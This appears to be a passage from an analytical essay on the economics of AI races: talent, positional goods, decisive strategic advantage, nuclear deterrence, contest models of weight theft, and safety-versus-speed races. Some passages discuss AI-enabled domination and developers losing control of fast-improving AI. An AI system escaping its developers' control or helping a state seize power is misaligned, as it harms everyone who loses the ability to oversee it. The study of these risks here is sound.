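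Such limits protect both labour and knowledge, which neither a non-compete clause nor a trade-secret trial does. But researchers who stay at home hear less about others' work, and a Chinese scientist working abroad may hesitate to return if she might not be able to leave again. A government that holds a researcher, like an army that captures a laboratory, may also be unable to tell whether she is doing her best work.

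### Is talent the scarcest input?

Researchers disagree about how much talent matters compared with data and compute. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that data and compute, rather than talent or clever designs alone, have become the decisive assets. They use DeepSeek as a test case. Its efficient design narrowed the gap with richer companies, but in their view it eased the shortage of compute without removing it. They also report the opposing view that open data, artificial data and better ideas let small companies overcome the advantages of large ones.

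DeepSeek can be cited as evidence for the importance of either chips or talent. It needed chips, but skilled people found ways to do more with the ones it had. Ho and colleagues' estimate that training gets about six times cheaper each year is broader evidence that talent matters, since better methods are largely the work of researchers. But followers can use those methods too, so talent matters more to a developer that wants to stay ahead than to one that is content to follow.

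Korinek and Vipra give an example that is evidence against talent being the main barrier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three in the ranking they used. They take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. But Musk could freely buy chips and hire experienced people. Money may buy much less for a country whose researchers want to emigrate, or one that foreign researchers cannot or will not move to.

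AI has since changed the question by taking over part of the work. It now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If talent meant the ability to write code, it would no longer be especially scarce there. But researchers also choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. Let s be the share of research time that coding used to take, and a the fraction of that coding time that AI saves. If nothing else changes, research speeds up by a factor of

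1 / (1 − sa).

If coding takes up half of research time and AI saves 80% of that, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI saved all the coding time, research would only double in speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Experiments also need chips, and faster coding can leave researchers waiting for chips.

The effect on the value of people depends on what they do. An engineer who mainly turned other people's ideas into code now competes with a machine, while a researcher who is good at choosing experiments can get many more of them carried out, so her time may be worth more. Pay for a small group could keep rising even as laboratories need fewer people overall. The claim that talent is the scarcest input would then be true only of that group.

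Even top researchers' skill would stop being rivalrous if AI learned to choose and interpret experiments as well as they do. In the earlier example, one copy of a trillion-weight model occupied eight chips at $6 an hour each, or $48 an hour. A researcher on $62.5 million a year who works 2,500 hours earns $25,000 an hour. A copy could take 500 times as long to do the same work and still cost less, and a developer could run thousands of copies day and night.

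The supply of research labour would then depend mostly on compute. A country short of scientists could make up part of the shortage with chips, if others would sell it any, so export controls would restrict its research labour as well as its computing. Limits on travel would matter less, because the knowledge that now leaves with an emigrant would also be in a model's weights. A spy who copied those weights would get all at once the skills that a competitor now has to acquire by hiring people one at a time.

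## Being ahead is rival even when the technology is not

Suppose every government in the world receives the weights of the best AI model overnight. The developer still has its own copy, and its country can still do everything it could before, such as write the same software and run as many copies on the same chips. But its generals can no longer count on better advice than the enemy gets, and governments that used to rent the model no longer have to worry about being cut off. If the model can find flaws in other countries' software, those countries can now use it to find and fix the flaws themselves.

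If state B copies state A's best model, A can still use the model but loses its lead. Let C_A and C_B be the capabilities of the best models that A and B have. A's lead is C_A − C_B and B's is C_B − C_A, and these always add up to zero, so being ahead is completely rival even though the model is non-rival in use. B can also improve its relative position without gaining any capability, by damaging A's. If B sabotages A's next training run, B gets no model but is less far behind than it would have been.

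Even after that night, countries with more chips could still make more use of the model.

### Goods whose value depends on who else has them

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods, whose value depends on how much of them other people have. A university degree helps someone get a job partly because other applicants lack one. If everyone gets a degree, employers start asking for a second, and people have to study longer for the same chance at a job. But students may also learn something useful, which keeps its value however many others learn it. The value of an AI model is likewise only partly positional.

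Scholars of international relations have long argued about how much states mind a rival gaining more than they do. Joseph Grieco (1988) wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds the gap. If a deal brings A $100 billion and B $150 billion, U for A is 100 − 50k, so A refuses if k is above 2. In the overnight example, V is at best zero, because the leader gets nothing it didn't already have. U is then −kW, which is negative for any k above zero. A leader that cares even slightly about its rank therefore has a reason not to give its model away for nothing.

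Robert Powell (1991) argued that k, a state's sensitivity to a rival's gains, depends on whether the rival could later use those gains to win a war. States worry much less when war would be so damaging that neither side would consider it. Duncan Snidal (1991) added that the worry weakens when many states are involved, since a state that does badly against one partner may do well against others. Snidal's point is less reassuring for AI, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. Powell's argument is more useful here because it shifts the question from states' attitudes to the factual matter of whether a state can use an AI lead to coerce or defeat another.

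### What makes an asset strategic

Governments call many things strategic without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization.

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on the country that a company or a branch of the armed forces ignores when it makes decisions. Nationalization is the extent to which those effects help one nation and not its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership.

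Because the formula multiplies the three, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. A rival good may therefore not be strategic if it is easy to buy. Machine guns, for example, are important, but almost any state can make or buy them without special effort. A non-rival good can be strategic if its benefits stay within the country. Published research in basic science is important and companies underfund it, but it is not strategic because its benefits cross borders.

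Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which such externalities arise. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Logic | Why companies' own choices fall short | Example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Experience and scale protect established producers, so entering is slow and risky | Aircraft engines | Using one model to build the next |
| Infrastructure | The benefits spread across the economy, and the investor captures few of them | American railways, 1850–1890 | AI tools in every office and factory |
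| Dependency | Buyers ignore the national cost of a supplier cutting them off | Nitrates in the First World War | Advanced chips |

Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and a British blockade stopped the shipments during the First World War. Germany might have lost the war much sooner if its chemists had not learned to make a synthetic substitute. Chinese firms remained behind in aircraft engines despite state support, because development was expensive and much of the skill came from long practice.

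In 2021 Ding and Dafoe judged that AI was strategic mainly as infrastructure. They expected it to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity had, and to need many further inventions. They thought policymakers paid too much attention to dependency. They also warned that the logics can conflict. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment, so export controls that exploited China's dependence could shift sales, and the experience they bring, to European and Japanese competitors.

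Their verdict still seems right about economic growth, but it now understates the other two logics. The cumulative logic is stronger because leading developers keep many of their methods secret, spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing and use their own models to write most of their code. It is still weaker than in aircraft engines, since followers in AI are months behind. Dependency also deserves more attention than it did in 2021, because few companies can make the chips and developers will pay a lot to rent them. Offices may adopt AI much faster than the decades electricity took, because a firm can start using it over the internet without rebuilding its factory. Armies and factories may not adopt it that quickly, because they have to buy machines and retrain people.

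### Is the lead worth fighting for?

The argument that an AI lead is a prize worth fighting for needs four premises:

1. What a state gets from AI depends on how its AI compares with its rivals'.
2. A state can turn a lead into economic or military power.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the state to do so.
4. The leader cannot credibly share what it gains.

If one of these four premises is false, a state may still want to be ahead, but it has much less reason to use force. Someone who is 70% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 24% confident that all four are true.

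How much the payoff from AI depends on being ahead varies by use. A cancer drug designed with AI works just as well if another country has the same model, and patients gain if that country discovers a second drug. A company selling access to a model has to lower its price when a competitor offers an equal one, though customers gain what the company loses. Being ahead matters most in spying and war, because a better plan is worth little against an enemy whose plan has improved equally. Payoffs therefore depend on rank in the uses that most concern defence ministries, but mostly not in those that would do the most for living standards.

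### A lead has to be put to use

Germany had better radar than Britain in the 1930s. According to Ding and Dafoe, the German navy developed it without telling the air force, and nobody set up a way to pass warnings from radar stations to fighter squadrons. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to intercept them. Britain connected its less advanced radar to a working air defence system.

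The American military had similar trouble with software in the 1980s. Its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. Pentagon officials called a conference to standardise the languages, but the Air Force sent nobody, even though it was developing one of the most complex software systems of the time.

Ding has since developed this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which took many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. If the benefit of AI is roughly capability times the share of work that uses it, a country with a model 30% better but half as much adoption gets only 65% of its rival's benefit. On this view, a state that wants power should prioritize training its workforce and reforming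 its ministries over having the best model.

This argument is persuasive about national wealth, but it depends on the benefits coming from many users. A single team with one very capable model could find a way into an enemy's communications even if no one else in the country had adopted AI. AI might also speed up its own adoption if it can fit itself into old software and procedures.

### Could a small lead become decisive?

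A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term, described it in 2014 as enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder could keep its position indefinitely, and suggests that a small early lead in AI might compound into a much larger one.

The usual mechanism is AI that does AI research. Each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, which helps to build the one after that faster still. Let Tₙ be the time needed to build generation n. If each generation makes research s times as fast, but the next step needs h times as much research, then

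Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ × h / s.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, s is 2, and later steps are no harder, so h is 1. The leader finishes successive generations after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25 months. A follower that started three months later and progresses in the same way has finished only two generations when the leader finishes its fifth. If h is also 2, every generation takes 12 months, and the follower stays a quarter of a generation behind permanently. The argument therefore depends on whether research gets harder as quickly as AI gets better at it, which nobody knows.

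*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress accelerates in this way. But even in the explosive case above, the follower reaches the fifth generation three months after the leader. The leader would have to win within those three months, or use them to stop the follower's research. If it merely held its lead, both sides would soon have very powerful AI, unless progress kept accelerating without limit.

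*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives further reasons for doubt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The paper suggests that domination may depend on the size of the lead, so that a leader at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can shrink the lead by stealing the leader's model weights, or stop it growing by attacking data centres. Weapons also have to be manufactured, and robotics has progressed slowly.

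They also point out that the leader has to keep control of its own AI. Very fast progress leaves less time to check that each new model does what its developers intend. If the developers lost control of it, no state would have the advantage, not even the one that won the race. This objection is strongest when progress is fast enough to make a small lead decisive.

### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, one way this could happen is through cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might also help to locate missiles and submarines, or control drone swarms that attack them.

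An attacker would need near-perfect success. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the chance of stopping each warhead is 99.9%, the chance of stopping them all rises to about 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each warhead is stopped independently of the others. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might stop every warhead or none. But the attacker could hardly test it in advance without revealing it, and the defender can keep separate systems, submarines with sealed orders, or an automatic launch system such as the Soviet Union's "dead hand". A leading state would have to risk its cities on software it had never tried against the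 real target. A lead of some months seems unlikely to justify that much trust in the software, though a lead of many generations is hard to reason about.

A lead can be dangerous even when it is too small to prevent retaliation. A state that fears for its weapons may put them on higher alert, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the opposite danger, that a state may enter a confrontation believing it can still retaliate, unaware that an enemy has compromised its systems. Deterrence works only if each side knows what the other can do, and secret cyberattacks take away some of that knowledge.

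### What a smaller prize does to the race

Doubts about a decisive advantage should make racing less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a simple game between two states. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then lower two of them. They lower the payoff when both states race because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because winning may not bring domination.

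| State's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after both corrections | 3 | 1 |

With the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer so after the corrections. They are right, but only because the state now gets 3 either way if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is still better. If p is the chance that the rival races, the state gets 3 − 2p on average by racing and 3 − 3p by holding back, so even a small suspicion that the rival will race favours racing.

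Their case therefore also depends on their claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. Holding back is worth 1.5 if it leaves a 50% chance that the rival races, while racing is worth 1.2 if it raises that chance to 90%. They also expect cooperation to bring separate benefits, which would break the tie in favour of restraint. Whether a state should race then depends less on the size of the prize than on whether its rival can see it holding back and would respond.

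### How long a lead has to last

A lead of a few months is long enough for some purposes but far too short for others. Hackers can use a newly found software flaw within days. An army that wants a new drone has to design it, build it in large numbers and train people to use it, which usually takes years. By then the rival will have a model as good as the one that designed the drone.

But the leader improves too. A state that is always six months ahead may never have long to exploit any one model, yet it may always know of some flaws that its rival has not found. A steady lead is useful for espionage and bargaining, but it probably isn't enough to conquer anyone. The premise that a lead lasts long enough therefore holds for secret, limited uses of power but looks doubtful for domination.

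### What a leader can share

A leader can share most of what makes its lead useful, though not the lead itself. It could rent its model to the rival, share the profits or hand over the weights.

If the rival rents access, the leader can cut it off. Handing over the weights is more credible, since the leader cannot take them back, but it covers only the present model. The rival would also want a promise about later models, and would need some way to inspect the leader's data centres before relying on it, because developers already keep unreleased models that outsiders know little about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that verification and penalties could make such agreements work, and note that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

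The leader might also promise not to abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses "trampling" to describe the fear among foreign governments that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival. A promise not to trample others is hard to enforce once the leader is strong enough to ignore them. This commitment problem can make preventive war tempting. The premise that a lead cannot be shared is therefore most plausible when the expected lead is largest. If AI brings only a modest advantage, the rival keeps enough power to punish a broken agreement.

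### A code-breaking method is worth most while few have it

Knowledge can be non-rival and still lose value as it spreads. For example, in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so anyone could find them. They do not affect post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

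Three days earlier, American cybersecurity agencies had warned of the discoveries but said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which a thief would also need.

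Any number of spies can use the same code-breaking method without wearing it out. But each one who uses it may give it away, through a leak or because a victim notices, and then everyone changes their codes. If each of n holders has a chance q of giving the method away in any month, it stays secret for an average of

1 / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) months.

If q is 2%, a single holder can expect 50 months, but five holders can expect only about ten. A warning, by contrast, helps defenders more when more people hear it and replace their encryption. The companies and the government could serve both aims by publishing the warning and withholding the method.

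The method would keep some value even after everyone changed codes. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A state that recorded messages in 2026 could still read them with a method it obtained in 2029, whatever encryption people used by then. A latecomer would therefore still have some reason to steal the method.

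VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, that it is unclear whether all of them did, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal it. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Either job could give it a reason to want few people to know such methods, but nothing public shows which mattered here.

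A pause would leave less for a spy to steal, but it would not stop others from making the same discovery. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully but not slow their research, because mathematics cannot be confined to one country or a few laboratories. She is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The episode supports her argument, because two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and a third could do the same.

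The timetable for replacing the old encryption makes secrecy look even less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to finish the transition. The NSA now wants the most sensitive networks to move faster. If foreign developers are only months behind, they could find the weaknesses years before the agencies finish.

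## How much rivals spend on a contested prize

A government that wants a better AI model can pay engineers to build one or pay spies to steal one. The economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into "appropriation of goods produced by others". Most economists after him studied only production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first model of the choice between the two, in 1954, and say that hardly anyone developed it further until about 1990.

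In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict by how the two sides' inputs combine. In conflict, each side's effort cancels some of the other's, as a guard's does a spy's, whereas two engineers on a project add to each other's work. In what they call pure conflict, nobody else benefits from the effort. Stealing and guarding model weights comes close. Training a better model to stay ahead of a competitor doesn't, because customers get a better model even if the developer mainly wanted to win them from a rival.

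Contest theory predicts how much two sides will spend trying to win something from each other. It therefore gives a rough idea of how much spending a dispute over an AI model would divert from productive work.

### From spending to the chance of winning

Suppose two rivals spend x₁ and x₂. The usual formula, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, gives the first rival a chance of winning of

p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ).

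Economists call this a contest success function. The contest's decisiveness, m, is how strongly the odds respond to spending. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. Skaperdas showed in 1996 that formulas of this type follow from a few axioms. But in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a function from data, so any value of m for espionage against an AI laboratory is a guess.

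Let the winner get W and the loser S. The first rival can then expect

p₁W + (1 − p₁)S − x₁ = S + p₁(W − S) − x₁.

It gets at least S whatever happens, so it is really competing for the difference, W − S. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by

m x₁ᵐ⁻¹ x₂ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)².

If the rivals are equal and both spend x, this simplifies to m / 4x. Each keeps spending until one more unit brings in only one unit of expected gain, which happens when m(W − S) / 4x = 1. So each spends

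x = m(W − S) / 4.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this formula for a contest in which the loser gets nothing. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, allow separate prizes for the winner and loser, with m fixed at 1. The formula holds only when m is at most 2. When m is 2, the rivals together spend the entire difference between winning and losing. When m is above 2, either rival would do better to spend nothing and accept the loser's payoff, S.

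### Three contests with the same first prize

In each of these cases W is 100 and m is 1.

| What happens to the loser | S | W − S | Each side spends | Each side expects, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gets nothing | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| It can make a good copy | 80 | 20 | 5 | 85 |
| The winner dominates it | −50 | 150 | 37.5 | −12.5 |

The first case resembles a fight over an oil field, and the rivals spend half the prize's value on the fight. In the second case the winner's prize is just as large, but the rivals spend a fifth as much because losing leaves them only a little worse off than winning. In the third, each side expects to end up 12.5 worse off than if the prize had never existed. But neither can stop spending, because a side that spent nothing would certainly lose and end up at −50.

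Whether the good is rival in use matters only through its effect on W and S. Oil is rival, but a country that can buy plenty of it elsewhere for slightly more has an S close to W and little reason to fight over a particular field. Weights are non-rival, yet a government that expects to be coerced if it lacks them faces the third case. A lead is always rival, but competitors will not spend much on it if second place is comfortable.

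If the loser's copy also takes customers from the winner, W falls too. With W at 90 and S at 80, each side would spend only 2.5. Adding rivals raises total spending. If five equal parties compete for the first prize and four of them get nothing, each spends 16, for a total of 80.

### A poorer rival may spend just as much

Real rivals are seldom equal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which each side divides its resources between "guns" and "butter", and the winner takes all the butter that the two produce. If both are equally good at producing butter, each spends

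G = R̄ × m / (m + 1)

on guns, where R̄ is their average resources. With resources of 120 and 80 and m at 1, each spends 50. That is 42% of what the richer side has and 63% of what the poorer has. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 units of butter, so the richer side's extra resources have brought it no advantage. Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side gains relatively more from taking than from producing, so it puts more of what it has into taking.

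The exact result holds only if the poorer side has more than a third of the richer side's resources and everything either side produces is contested. The second condition doesn't fully hold for AI, since a spy can copy a model but can't take the data centre. Still, the incentive probably carries over, because a country with too few chips to keep its engineers busy gives up little research by assigning some of them to espionage.

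### Peace is possible under a different formula

Under Tullock's formula, two rivals with something to gain never both spend nothing. If one did, the other could win for certain by spending almost nothing. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw, since peace does occur. He proposed that the odds might depend on the difference in spending instead of the ratio:

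p₁ = 1 / (1 + eᵏ⁽ˣ² ⁻ ˣ¹⁾),

where x1 and x2 in the exponent are the two sides' spending and k measures how much a given difference matters. Starting from zero on both sides, the first unit of spending raises the chance of winning by k / 4. So neither side spends anything as long as k(W − S) is at most 4.

If k is 0.04, as in Hirshleifer's example, the rivals stay at peace when W − S is 100 or less. They would spend nothing in the case with the copy but would spend when the loser faces domination.

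He thought the ratio formula suited a battle on open ground with full information, and the difference formula suited struggles with hiding places and poor information. AI espionage looks more like the second kind, and a government that spends nothing on spies may still get an equal model when somebody publishes one. But a developer that spends nothing on security will probably lose its weights, as the ratio formula implies. Neither formula fits perfectly, but under both, rivals spend less when the gap between winning and losing is smaller.

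### When copying is easy, who pays for the original?

Low spending is good when rivals are contesting something that already exists, but it can be bad when someone must first pay to create it. Suppose a model costs 50 to develop. Its developer would earn 100 as the only seller, but only 40 if an imitator sold a copy. The imitator would also earn 40, and customers would gain 60 from lower prices. The model would then be worth 140 in total, before development costs, but a developer that expects the copy will not build it because earnings of 40 would not cover the cost.

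Firms may spend too little on research when others can benefit from it for free. Arrow and Romer identified this problem, which is nearly the reverse of rivals spending too much in a fight over a prize. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such underinvestment is especially likely in exploratory research on AI safety, which has large upfront costs and produces results that competitors can use without paying.

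Chowdhury and Sheremeta show how the same effect works within a contest. If the loser gets a benefit equal to a fraction β of what the winner spent, each side spends W / (4 + β). With W at 100, each side spends 25 if the loser gets no such benefit (β = 0) and 20 if the benefit equals everything the winner spent (β = 1). They compare this to research in countries that do not protect intellectual property, where each firm has a strong incentive to let the others do the work.

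Competition for customers has the opposite effect. A developer counts every customer it takes from a competitor as a gain, although much of that revenue has only moved from one company to another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures how quickly this happens. Competition from other products lowered a frontier model's market share by 2.56 log points in its first year, enough on its own to reduce the share by about 92%. Newer models from rivals accounted for four-fifths of that loss. So a developer might spend too much on taking customers and too little on work that would help everyone.

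Frontier developers spend billions of dollars each quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of investment. Underinvestment seems more plausible for research that a developer cannot use to gain a lead, which would include much safety work.

### Patent races and the value of speed

In a patent race, spending affects both who wins the prize and when it arrives, whereas in Tullock's contest it affects only who wins. Suppose two firms each have a constant chance of making a discovery, at rates of h₁ and h₂ a year. The first firm wins with probability h₁ / (h₁ + h₂), and the average wait for a discovery is 1 / (h₁ + h₂) years. If both rates are 0.25, the average wait is two years. If both firms double their rates, neither improves its odds of winning, but the public gets the invention a year sooner on average.

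If the rates are proportional to spending, the odds are the same as in a Tullock contest with m = 1. The firms' spending is then partly useful, although each would still prefer to spend less if the other did too.

In the early patent-race models of around 1980, each firm chose its investment once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes how later models let firms watch and respond to each other, so a firm might overtake its rival or give up. A patent gives the winner a legal right to exclude the loser, which keeps S low. AI developers mostly lack such a right over each other's capabilities, and a follower that is months behind can still sell a useful model. This may be why so many followers keep going.

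*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the follower's share of the market in its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, but puts that share at about zero because the winner takes all. Its argument for racing therefore applies much less to AI models that followers can imitate.

### Paying for speed with safety

A developer can also try to win by taking fewer precautions, which endangers everyone else too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the standard model of this. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

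A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. The number e is called enmity. In the notation of the earlier contests, W is 1 and S is 1 − e, so e is the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε / μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins one time in n anyway, and in that case the cut costs it ε in added risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

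s = μ / (en),

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that the greatest possible difference in capability matters as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Enmity e | Loser's payoff if the winner's AI is safe | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

Easier copying can therefore make a race safer as well as cheaper, provided it leaves the loser better off. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* about two states deciding whether to pause developing superintelligence. Assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, they find that the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for both states to prefer a pause.

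Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes disaster more likely. With two teams and the highest enmity in the table, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because both are tempted to cut corners when the race is close. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory game, though only winners bore the private risk, so losing players faced no penalty for recklessness.

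Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The models disagree because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Real developers react to each other month by month, so the newer model is the better guide on secrecy.

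*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the contest from the shared danger. In its scenario, three laboratories each receive the same amount if no catastrophe occurs, and the commercial winner receives an additional three times that amount. The scenario assumes that racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

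| Arrangement | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 18 | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 | 6% |

Gan makes clear that these results are for an invented scenario, and they depend on which of the two forces is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. The rest arises because each laboratory neglects the danger it creates for the others.

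Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Economists who want more innovation worry about this same loss of incentive, but whether it is a failure here depends on how dangerous the research is. Actual releases would slow the race less, because developers publish late and keep some research private. Foreign competitors could also use the published research, a possibility Gan's model leaves out.

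### Guarding, selling or releasing

A developer has some choice over how large the contest for its model becomes. The symmetrical formula needs a change here, because the owner of a stolen model still has it. Suppose the owner gets W and the rival S while the rival has no copy, and each gets 60 once both have one. The owner then loses L = W − 60 from a theft, and the rival gains G = 60 − S. With m at 1, the same reasoning as before gives

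defence = L²G / (L + G)² and theft = G²L / (L + G)²,

and the theft succeeds with probability G / (L + G). The values of W and S in the table are assumptions, chosen to show the direction of each effect.

| Owner's policy | W | S | Spent on theft | Spent on defence | Chance of theft | Owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the model | 100 | 0 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 60% | 66.4 |
| Sell access that the rival trusts | 90 | 40 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 40% | 70.8 |
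| Sell access that the rival thinks has an even chance of ending | 90 | 20 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 57% | 65.5 |
| Release the weights | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | none needed | 60 |

If the owner guards the model, the rival spends more than the owner, because it gains more from a theft than the owner loses. By contrast, each side would spend 25 in a fight over an oil field worth 100.

Skaperdas and Vaidya allow one side to have a built-in advantage, which can represent better security. If each unit spent on defence were nine times as effective as a unit spent on theft, the chance of theft would fall from 60% to 14%. Both sides would also spend about half as much, so strong security can discourage spying as well as defeat it. The owner's expected payoff would rise from 66.4 to 89.4, so it should be willing to pay up to 23 for that level of security.

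Selling access raises S, because the rival gets some use from the model without stealing it. How much this reduces spending on the contest depends on whether the rival expects the access to last. When it fears being cut off, it spends about twice as much on theft, and in this example the owner ends up slightly worse off than if it had sold nothing. Sales also give the rival answers to imitate, and the table does not include the cost of preventing that. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation works poorly for long tasks, because a copy learns the original's answers without learning how to recover from mistakes. A rival that wants AI agents may therefore still be tempted to steal the model.

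Releasing the weights ends the contest over that model, since nobody needs to steal it. The two sides' combined expected payoff is 120, compared with 88 when the owner guards the model. But if the model cost 65 to develop, an owner that planned to release it would lose 5, and would build it only if it gained in some other way, such as by weakening a competitor. The contest over chips and the next model also continues. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that one developer's openness can lower a competitor's cost of adapting its own model, so a release may strengthen the rival in that contest.

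A developer can combine the policies by guarding its newest model, selling the previous one and releasing an older one. This keeps some reward for innovation while reducing what a thief can gain.

### Who else gets the model?

All of these contests leave out people who are not competing for the prize but could do harm with it. Commey's model of open-weight release, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), centres on them. If a developer withholds its AI model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies can find a substitute, while opportunistic attackers mostly cannot. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, can find one eventually.

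Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has a constant chance of getting one at every moment. If group i succeeds at a rate of λᵢ a year, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λᵢt). A release at that date adds the same fraction of the model's usefulness for that group. His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so a release after one year would add 39% of the model's usefulness for an adversary and 50% for a defender. It would add nearly 100% for an opportunistic attacker with no other source.

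Withholding a model can delay defenders more than it delays the spies it is meant to stop, while still stopping many petty criminals. To weigh these effects, Commey compares four policies by their benefits, the harm they allow and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. With his baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it 1.72 years later. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, permanent control is third, and publishing with minimal restrictions is last.

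He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
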